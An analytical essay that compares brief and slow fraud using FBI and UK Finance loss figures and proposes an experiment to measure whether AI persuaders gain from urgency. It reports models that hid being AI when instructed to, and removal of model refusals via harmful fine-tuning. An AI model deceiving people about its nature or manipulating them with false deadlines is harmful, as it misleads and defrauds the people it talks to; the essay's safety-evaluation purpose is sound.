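Phishing counts as mostly brief because the victim usually has to do only one thing, such as enter a password. Government impersonation often involves a demand for immediate payment. But some cases must take much longer, such as those in which fake officials or technicians use couriers to collect cash or gold. The FBI recorded about 725 complaints about couriers, with an average loss of around $430,000, and most people could not hand over that much within a few hours.

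Tech support fraud can be a single call about a virus, or it can continue with more calls from people posing as the victim's bank or the police. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates an email account to redirect a payment. The criminal may have spent weeks reading the company's mail to find the right invoice, though the victim may see only one message.

Romance fraud depends on a relationship, which takes time to build. Cryptocurrency schemes account for $7.2 billion of the investment losses, and the FBI describes them as long-term scams. When victims try to withdraw their money, the criminals ask for more in taxes and fees.

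Scam types that are mostly brief make up 57% of the complaints in the table but only 6% of the losses, while mostly slow types make up 24% of the complaints and 61% of the losses. The average investment complaint involves 105 times as much money as the average phishing complaint. Brief deception is therefore the better subject for someone who wants to protect as many people as possible, and slow fraud for someone who wants to prevent the largest losses.

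This result doesn't depend much on how the mixed types are classified. If all tech support fraud and business email compromise were classified as brief, the brief types would still account for only 39% of the losses in the table. Investment and romance fraud account for 46% of all losses reported to IC3, including losses from crimes not in the table. Investment scams also rank first in separate FTC figures, with losses of $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

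The averages are less informative about individual victims, because a few very large losses can raise an average a long way and the FBI doesn't publish medians. About 10% of people who filed complaints involving cryptocurrency lost more than $100,000, so the typical investment victim probably lost well under $118,500. Many of the phishing complaints probably involved no loss.

The complaint counts are also less complete than the losses. The FBI's tables by crime type cover only about 768,000 of the million complaints. The missing 240,000 account for about $0.6 billion in losses, so including them would not change the ranking by money, but it could change each crime type's share of complaints.

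### Losses that begin with a stolen password

Phishing losses look small partly because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. Suppose an employee enters a password on a fake page on Monday, and a criminal uses the account on Thursday to change the bank details on an invoice. The FBI will probably count the loss as business email compromise. If anyone files a separate complaint about the fake page, that complaint will show no loss.

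The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes a similar sequence for personal accounts. A criminal posing as bank staff gets the customer's login details and one-time code, resets the password and quickly wires the money away. The customer may be involved for only a few seconds, and the criminal can carry out the theft without them.

Account takeover isn't one of the FBI's crime types, so its losses must be spread across other types. The annual report puts them at $359.7 million from about 4,700 complaints, which is more than the total for phishing. (The earlier notice gave over 5,100 complaints and $262 million by November. The FBI notes that its classifications can change as it learns more.)

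Brief frauds would still rank behind investment and romance fraud in the FBI's data even if every dollar lost to business email compromise, tech support fraud, data breaches, identity theft, card and cheque fraud, SIM swaps and ransomware had begun with a brief deception. Together with phishing and government impersonation, those losses total about $8.5 billion, compared with $9.6 billion for investment and romance fraud.

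Costs missing from the data could change the ranking. The FBI's total for ransomware, software that blocks access to a computer until the owner pays, is only $32 million. It normally excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and some organisations report no loss figure. Clorox alone claims to have lost almost 12 times as much in the intrusion that allegedly began with calls to its help desk. If brief deception starts many intrusions like that one, its total cost could be far higher than the losses reported in complaints.

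Many victims never complain. In the alliance's 2026 American survey, only 4% reported an incident to the authorities. In a Gallup survey, 65% of American adults said they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 scam. People who lose $200 have less reason to find out than people who lose their savings, so complaints probably miss more of the small, quick frauds. But shame may also keep victims of romance scams silent, and some victims of investment scams don't yet know they have lost anything.

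### Bank records in the United Kingdom

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) uses bank records, so its figures don't depend on whether victims complain to the police. UK Finance is the trade body for British banks, which have to refund many fraud victims, and it wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. This interest shouldn't affect how the report divides losses between types of fraud.

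In 2025, customers lost £576.4 million to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The figures count cases by account rather than by person and include only successful frauds. The averages below come from UK Finance's totals.

| Scam type | Cases | Losses | Average per case | Payments per case | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | 175,809 | £118.1 million | £670 | 1.5 | £450 |
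| Investment | 14,893 | £221.5 million | £14,900 | 3.8 | £3,900 |
| Romance | 6,335 | £39.2 million | £6,200 | 9.7 | £640 |
| Advance fee | 24,080 | £58.4 million | £2,400 | 3.5 | £700 |
| Invoice and mandate | 2,305 | £41.3 million | £17,900 | 1.6 | £11,100 |
| CEO | 197 | £5.6 million | £28,000 | 1.3 | £22,000 |
| Impersonation of police or bank | 6,016 | £55.5 million | £9,200 | 3.2 | £2,900 |
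| Other impersonation | 18,435 | £36.9 million | £2,000 | 1.7 | £1,200 |

Scam types again rank differently by number of cases than by money lost. Purchase scams make up 71% of cases but 20% of losses, while investment scams make up 6% of cases and 38% of losses. Investment and romance scams together account for 45% of losses, close to their 46% share of losses reported to the FBI.

The number of payments roughly indicates how long a scam lasts. Romance victims make nearly ten on average, which UK Finance takes as a sign that criminals build trust over time and usually start with small amounts. A slow fraud is therefore often a series of payments, with a chance to check before each one. The average bank or police impersonation case involves three payments, but a fake bank employee can obtain several during one call, so that average doesn't show that these scams are slow.

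Slow frauds don't always cost each victim more than quick ones. In the UK, someone posing as a bank employee or police officer takes more per case than a romance fraudster, and over four times as much per payment. In the American data, the average loss is larger for romance complaints than for government impersonation complaints. Romance fraud may involve larger sums in the US, but the two countries' categories also differ. For example, the FBI includes scams by people posing as relatives in distress under romance.

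Like the click rates for routine workplace emails, the British figures suggest that a quick deception can succeed without urgency, by seeming ordinary. In CEO fraud, a criminal poses as a senior manager and asks an employee for an urgent payment. In invoice fraud, the criminal changes the bank details for a bill that the victim already expects to pay, which requires no urgency. Both can work with a single message, but invoice fraud took more than seven times as much money in total. CEO fraud took more per case, though there were only 197 cases.

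Slow frauds can also involve pressure to act quickly. UK Finance reports that investment fraudsters often cold-call people and rush them by claiming an offer is available for a limited time. Some investment losses therefore result from hurried decisions, but no published figure shows how many.

Losses to bank and police impersonation in the UK fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, while losses to investment scams rose from £171.7 million to £221.5 million. UK Finance thinks the fall is probably due to public campaigns and to warnings that customers see when they make a payment. It argues that these warnings work less well against investment scams because victims who trust the payee ignore them. This fits the threat model, in which slow fraudsters win enough trust that the target doesn't check.

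AI voices and writing improved between 2021 and 2025, so the fall is some evidence against the idea that AI has made bank impersonation much more profitable. But better defences could have hidden such an effect. In the US, by contrast, losses to government impersonation nearly doubled, from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025.

Unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment without the customer's permission, cost another £703.4 million in the UK in 2025. When it is included, investment and romance scams account for only 20% of the combined total. The largest part, £423.5 million, came from purchases with stolen card details. UK Finance says criminals often trick customers into disclosing the one-time codes that approve such purchases, which is the kind of brief act that current AI tests leave out. But criminals also get card details from data breaches, and UK Finance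 doesn't say how much of the loss began with deception.

The brief frauds (CEO fraud and the two kinds of impersonation) cost £98 million, compared with £261 million for the slow ones (investment and romance scams). If just 23% of unauthorised losses also began with a brief deception, the two totals would be about equal. That is plausible, so the British data don't show which kind costs more.

The FBI's data contain little of this card fraud, probably because banks usually refund it and customers see no need to complain to the police. The FBI received 18,774 complaints about card and cheque fraud, while banks in Britain, a much smaller country, recorded 3.8 million cases of card fraud. This is a good reason not to treat the FBI's ranking as a measure of all fraud.

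Slow scams account for an even larger share of victims' losses from authorised fraud after refunds than they do before. British victims got back 80% of the money they lost to impersonation scams but only 48% of what they lost to investment scams. After refunds, which are still a cost to the banks, investment and romance victims were missing about £128 million, compared with £23 million for victims of CEO fraud and impersonation.

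### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's 2025 report is its first to give a total for AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses.

AI-related losses are even more concentrated in slow fraud than fraud losses overall. Across all complaints, investment and romance fraud cost about nine times as much as phishing and government impersonation. Among AI-related complaints, they cost about 38 times as much ($651 million versus $17 million). Business email compromise accounts for another $30 million in AI-related losses. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, as in the Florida case, account for a little over $5 million.

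These figures are evidence against the strong form of the claim, which requires AI to add more harm in fast attacks than in slow ones. The FBI's description of how criminals use AI also fits slow fraud. Investment scammers use it to hold thousands of different conversations and to make videos in which celebrities seem to endorse the scheme.

But the evidence is weak, because the FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI. A victim who invested in a fake "AI trading" product could qualify even if the criminals used no AI. Such complaints would add most to investment fraud, the type that already dominates. People who exchange messages with a scammer for months also have more chances to suspect AI than people who answer one phone call.

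Many victims must also fail to mention AI because they never notice it. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where AI-related losses are only 7% of the total. In the Kaspersky survey, 65% of victims thought scammers had used AI to deceive them. Neither figure measures how often criminals actually used AI, and much of the gap could be because Kaspersky asked about it directly, while people who complain to the FBI may not think to mention it.

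The FBI's breakdown is also incomplete. The AI-related complaints in its table by crime type add up to about 13,500, not 22,364, and the losses to about $799 million. For complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, one table gives losses of $659 million and another gives $742 million. The figures are good enough to show that investment fraud leads, but not to compare smaller categories precisely.

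Even an accurate count of AI-related losses wouldn't measure uplift, the harm that AI adds. A scammer who used a model to write messages might have taken the same amount with messages written by hand. To estimate uplift, researchers would need to compare similar scams with and without AI, or find out how many more people criminals can deceive by using it.

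## How a test of short, high-pressure persuasion could be built

Complaints and bank records can't show how much a deadline or an AI adds to a fraud's chance of success, because criminals don't assign either one at random. An experiment can, but it would have to reproduce the central feature of the threat model, which is that the attacker wins if the target acts before finishing a check.

### Compliance and checking as a race

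Suppose someone has received a fraudulent request and hasn't yet responded. At any moment they may comply, which happens at a rate of *c* per minute, or finish a check, which happens at a rate of *v* per minute. A check always exposes the fraud, and the request expires after *T* minutes, the decision window. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(*c*+*v*)*t*). Adding up the chance of complying at each moment from 0 to *T* gives the probability that the attack succeeds:

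*P* = *c*/(*c*+*v*) × (1 − e^(−(*c*+*v*)*T*))

The fraction is the chance that compliance comes before checking, if either happens. The part in brackets is the chance that either happens before the window closes. The rates in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | *c* | *v* | *T* | Comply | Check | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 | 26% | 52% | 22% |
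| Checking rate halved | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 32% | 32% | 37% |
| Compliance rate doubled | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Window cut to 3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3 | 12% | 24% | 64% |
| False 3-minute deadline that doubles compliance and halves checking | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 | 52% | 26% | 22% |

Cutting the window to three minutes more than halves the attacker's success, because people have less time to comply as well as less time to check. A deadline therefore helps the attacker only if it changes how people behave. With a three-minute window, the compliance rate would have to be about 2.4 times as high to bring success back to 26%. Even if the deadline stopped everyone from checking, the compliance rate would still have to double.

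The last row is closer to a real scam. The caller claims only three minutes remain but would still take the money after ten, so the target feels hurried and the attacker loses no time. In this model, an attacker gains more from a false deadline that people believe than from a real one.

A test that records only the share of people who comply can't show how an attack worked. Halving the checking rate raises that share from 26% to 32%, but so does raising the compliance rate by about 29%. The share of people who complete a check differs, at 32% in the first case and 49% in the second. An easier way to check might help against the first attack, while countering the second requires making the request itself less convincing.

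Researchers can easily estimate the two rates if they record times. To get the compliance rate, they divide the number of people who complied by the total minutes all participants spent before complying, checking or running out of time. To get the checking rate, they divide the number who checked by the same total. In the starting case, about 259 of 1,000 people would comply over a total of 5,180 minutes, which gives a compliance rate of 0.05 per minute.

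Real people won't have constant rates. Many who comply will do so in the first minute, and someone who has hesitated for eight minutes may never comply. Some people will refuse without checking, and if they do so at a rate of 0.05 per minute, success in the starting case falls from 26% to 22%. Others will "check" by calling a number the attacker gave them. The formula is mainly useful for deciding what to record.

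It also covers slow fraud, where the window is very long. Someone who doesn't refuse will eventually comply or check, and the share who comply depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If these targets are always five times as likely to pay as to check, 83% of them will eventually pay.

### A harmless experiment

Researchers could hire people for several days of ordinary online work, such as labelling pictures, and pay part of their wages into an account within the study. On the first day, everyone would receive instructions describing a help page where they could check within a minute or two whether a request is genuine. On one of the days, someone would contact each worker through the study's chat and ask them, on a false pretext, to give up two dollars from the account. The researchers would return all the money at the end.

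The experiment would vary three things independently:

- The decision window: the request expires after three minutes or stays open for 30.
- The urgency cue: the request does or doesn't claim that the worker must act soon.
- The persuader: an AI, a person, or a fixed message that never replies.

Assigning the time window and the urgency cue separately lets researchers distinguish their effects. A request that vanishes after three minutes without warning shows how much the lost time reduces the attacker's success. A request that claims to be urgent but stays open for half an hour sets a false deadline, which shows the effect of the claim alone.

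The researchers have to decide who receives the urgency cue, rather than leaving that choice to the persuader. In the Google DeepMind study, the model chose its own tactics, so a correlation between a tactic and an outcome could have several explanations. Surveys of victims have a similar problem. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) reports that urgency was the cue most strongly associated with paying, but only 16 of its respondents had paid, and people who have lost money may remember more pressure than people who haven't. In the experiment, AI and human persuaders assigned to conversations without the cue would have to avoid mentioning time, and someone would have to check the transcripts for lapses.

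The fixed message shows how much of the effect comes from the request alone and how much the conversation adds. The human persuaders should be experienced and have a reason to try hard, such as a commission, because a comparison with unmotivated students would overstate the AI's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost its lead over expert debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so researchers running the test should also record the length and speed of every reply.

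Some workers should receive a genuine request, confirmed by the help page, with the same wording and deadline as the false one. If the deadline raises compliance with genuine and false requests equally, people are simply responding to deadlines as they normally do at work. If it raises compliance with false requests more, it is probably making people worse at telling the two apart.

The researchers would record whether each person complied, refused, reported the request or ignored it, and how many seconds they took. They would also record when the person opened the help page and whether the person read as far as the answer, because some people will open the page, return to the chat and be talked out of finishing the check. If the AI reduces completed checks by more than the fixed message does, it has a skill that matters in fraud and that opinion tests don't measure.

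The next day, the researchers would ask everyone who complied whether they would do the same again, and offer them the chance to take the money back. Taking it back is better evidence of regret than a rating on a scale. The researchers would do this before revealing the deception, because once people know the request was false, nearly all of them will say they regret complying, and their answers won't show whether a night's reflection alone changed their minds.

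The researchers can't put anyone's savings at risk, but they could vary the amount at stake from $1 to $20 and see whether the effect of urgency grows or shrinks. Predicting the effect at $10,000 from a clear trend would still be risky, though less so than predicting it from a single amount.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose 10% of people comply without the urgency cue and 15% comply with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

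*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two compliance rates. This gives 683, and a slightly more exact method gives 686, so about 690 people per group is a reasonable target.

Testing whether an AI gains more from urgency than a human does is harder, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. If the cue adds 5 percentage points for a human and 10 for an AI, the interaction is 5 points. Detecting it takes about twice as many people in each of four groups, or roughly 5,500 in total. The full experiment has 12 combinations of window, cue and persuader. Researchers can pool the short and long windows for this comparison, so 690 people per combination would be enough, or 8,280 altogether.

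That is fewer than the 10,101 participants in the Google DeepMind study, but each one would cost more because they would work for several days and a third of them would need a human persuader. At ten minutes each, the conversations with human persuaders would take 460 hours. The genuine requests would require additional participants.

It is also optimistic to assume that the interaction is as large as the human effect. If urgency adds 7.5 points for the AI instead of 10, the interaction is half as large, and detecting it takes four times as many people. An experiment with 8,280 participants that found no interaction would therefore rule out only a large one.

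Changes in checking need a separate calculation, because percentages near 50% vary more by chance. With 690 people per group, the researchers could reliably detect a fall in the share who check from 50% to 42.5%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would require about 1,560 people per group.

### Objections to the test

A two-minute demand for money may require so little skill that every competent model does about as well as a fixed message. The test includes the fixed message to detect such a tie. A tie would make the test useless for ranking models, but it would also suggest that better models don't make each hurried attempt more dangerous. Developers could then run the test rarely and spend the money elsewhere.

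Differences between models are most likely to appear when the target hesitates, as many people did in the role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues. The study could show every participant the same reminder about the help page one minute into the chat, so that each model has to respond to similar doubt. Comparing models only on participants who hesitate on their own would be unfair, because a poor persuader causes more hesitation.

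A harder objection to answer is that AI contributes to fraud mostly through volume, voice and personalisation. In the email trial by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written messages had the same click rate as messages by human experts. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, journalists worked with Heiding to send nine AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked. The result shows that such emails can work on older people but not how much the AI added. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, emphasises that chatbots can produce endless variations at little cost.

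The total harm from a type of fraud is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the average loss. The proposed experiment measures only the success rate. If AI let criminals make ten times as many attempts, each no more convincing than before, harm could rise tenfold and the test would show no uplift.

Researchers can partly correct for this by reporting the cost per success. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated it at $0.50 to $1.16 for their automated caller, depending on how strongly they had warned the participants. Suppose a human caller earns $15 an hour and spends ten minutes on each target, while an AI call costs 40 cents. If the human succeeds with 12% of targets and the AI with 10%, each success costs about $21 for the human and $4 for the AI. The AI is slightly less dangerous when judged by success rate, but a criminal would probably prefer it because each success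 costs much less.

Voice and personalisation are easier to study, since researchers can add a version of the AI that speaks or one that knows the worker's job. No laboratory can measure how many attempts criminals actually make. The objection holds on this point, so the test would need to be used alongside investigations of real misuse.

Safety training raises a different problem, because a model that refuses to take part scores zero whatever its ability to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of requests to argue for plainly harmful acts, but almost never refused after the researchers trained it on harmful examples. Safeguards can also improve quickly. Google began work on the problem after the researchers contacted it, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less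 willing to argue for extreme positions.

Developers should test each model twice, once as released and once with the refusals removed, to see what an ordinary user could do with it and what an attacker could do by getting past the safeguards, which has sometimes been easy. Gressel and colleagues told models from three companies to hide that they were AI and then asked them about it in 300 separate sessions. The models never disclosed it. These models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

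Even with refusals removed, a test whose longest deadline is half an hour could miss a model that excels at slow fraud. Slow frauds cause some of the largest losses, so a low score could be falsely reassuring. Varying the length of contact as well would address this. Researchers could repeat the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, but randomly assign people to receive the request on the first day or the seventh, with or without a deadline. This would show whether a week of friendship makes urgency unnecessary or more effective. If the first and seventh days differed as much as the AI and human partners did in the original trial (46% and 18%), about 40 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

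### Deception, consent and debriefing

An experiment on fraud needs participants who don't know which request is false. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe ethics and accuracy as contradictory demands, because precautions that protect participants can change how the attack looks to them.

Studies inside companies have often gone ahead without asking for consent. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a large trial, neither obtained informed consent nor debriefed most of the employees afterwards. It defends this on the grounds that staff knew their company ran phishing exercises and received real phishing emails anyway, so the study added little risk. The company also didn't record any passwords. The study in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) was also unannounced, but it sent everyone an explanation at the end and gave them 60 days to opt out.

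The argument that people face the same risk every day is weaker for a live AI persuader. Few people regularly receive calls or messages from a system that responds to each of their doubts, and being talked into something can feel more humiliating than clicking a link. Volunteers from outside a company also haven't agreed to any security exercises. Researchers running the proposed experiment should therefore ask participants for consent.

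People can consent to deception without knowing what form it will take. The sign-up page would tell them that the study will mislead them at some point, that they won't lose any money and that they can leave at any time. Harris and colleagues did something similar when they told students to expect a scam call within three months. The warning will make people more suspicious and lower compliance, but it affects every group equally. It would distort the comparison between urgent and relaxed requests only if it made people especially suspicious of urgency, for example because they had learned to treat deadlines as a sign of fraud. Several days of routine work between the warning and the request would reduce this problem.

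*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) also proposes that a study's value must justify its deception, and that deception is never acceptable if it would significantly harm bystanders. In this test, a frightened participant might involve bystanders by calling their real bank or the police. The false request should therefore concern only the study's own account and come from an invented person, and participants should be able to get an answer from the help page at any hour.

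Researchers should also screen out people whom the experiment might distress, such as recent victims of fraud. Gressel and colleagues limited their trial to seven days, partly to avoid emotional attachment. People read the conversations twice a day, software scanned them for worrying words, and the researchers had rules for stopping. They report no harm to participants. For a request that lasts minutes, a person would have to be able to interrupt the chat at once.

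The debriefing has to undo any false belief and limit participants' embarrassment. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which also shows whether participants understood. A debriefing on fraud could also tell participants that many others complied and explain how to check a request in future.

A survey can avoid deception. Francia and colleagues chose one because a field trial would have meant sending deceptive messages that named real coworkers. A survey works well for learning which details people find convincing, but participants who know nothing is at stake have no reason to hurry. Deception seems necessary for measuring the effect of a deadline, though not for studying most other questions about phishing.

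Ethics boards will still restrict how much pressure researchers can apply. They might approve an invented administrative deadline, but not a threat of arrest or a crying relative. The experiment could therefore show whether mild urgency works, but would probably provide little evidence about panic.

### What simulated targets and counts of tactics can replace

Using language models as targets would avoid most of these ethical problems and cost far less. But there is direct evidence that models respond to pressure differently from people. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a match for an adult child. At chosen points, a model read the conversation so far and wrote a possible next reply from the customer, which Chen compared with the real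 one.

After a sales pitch, 75.2% of the simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45.3% of the real ones. After the agent pushed for a decision, 10.7% of the simulated customers resisted, compared with 18.9% of the real ones. Real customers who weren't going to buy often said they were busy, while simulated ones tended to ask about the price. A test with simulated targets could therefore make pressure look more effective than it is.

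Telling the simulated customers that they could lose interest made them more reluctant on average, but it didn't solve the problem, because they became too reluctant in conversations where the real customer went on to buy. The study covers one service in one country, and a model classified all the replies. The result for pushing is barely significant (*p* = 0.046), while the result for pitching is much stronger.

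A simulator can also match people's average behaviour without reacting to the same things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared how real and simulated users responded when a chatbot agreed or disagreed with them. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, reacting mainly to whether the chatbot was right. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude models came closer to the difference seen in real users.

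The proposed experiment depends on this kind of difference, because it aims to measure how much a deadline changes behaviour. A simulator would have to reproduce that change as well as the overall compliance rate. Researchers could confirm that it does only by running the same experiment with real people and comparing the results. They might then use the simulator to screen new models, repeating the comparison with people from time to time.

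Simulated targets are particularly likely to react differently from people to an urgent scam. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than people in online debates did. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which had models play both scammer and victim, acknowledges that language-only agents can't easily reproduce emotional reactions or actions outside the conversation, which is usually where a victim would check the scammer's claims. The direction of the error is unclear, because a test would overestimate the effect of pressure if simulated targets are too cooperative and underestimate it if they are insensitive to fear.

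Researchers could give a model a harmless goal and count how often it invents a deadline, asks for secrecy or discourages the target from checking. The target wouldn't need to be realistic. Kowal and colleagues argue that counting attempts avoids the ethical problems of human experiments and the doubts about simulated targets, because the count depends only on what the model writes. Google DeepMind already counts false urgency but has no separate category for discouraging checks, which would be useful and easy to add.

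Counting a model's manipulative tactics can show whether it behaves worse than its predecessor or whether a safeguard has stopped working, but not whether anyone would comply. In the Google DeepMind study, more manipulation often didn't bring more success. A company deciding whether to release a model could sensibly count tactics first, then use simulated targets to find faults in the test, and reserve human participants for measuring compliance.

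### Adding a timed request to existing tests

Adapting an existing conversation test would cost much less than building a new one. For example, the finance part of the Google DeepMind study could be changed so that the model itself asks for the stake during the chat, with a deadline for half the participants. A page of accurate information about the fund would let participants check the model's claims without leaving the study.

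| | Timed request in an existing test | Separate experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact before the request | One conversation | None from the persuader |
| Who makes the request | The model | An AI, a person or a fixed message |
| What the check reveals | That the model's case is one-sided | That the request is false |
| Opinion change in the same people | Measured | Not measured |
| Closest real situation | A pushy salesperson | A fraudulent call or message |

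The cheaper version has the advantage of measuring opinion change and timed compliance together, so it can test whether the models that shift opinions most are also the best at getting people to act quickly, which is the unresolved half of the weak claim. If the true correlation between the two scores were 0.5, researchers would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if the scores for each model were imprecise. Some of these could be different versions of the same model, or the same model with different instructions.

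But the request would come from an AI that participants had chosen to talk to, about a subject they had just discussed, so a deadline that had no effect in this test might still work in a fraudulent call. If the deadline did have an effect, that would be a good reason to pay for the separate experiment. For a company that already runs conversation tests, the timed request is the better first step, as long as participants have a real chance to check and the researchers record whether they do.
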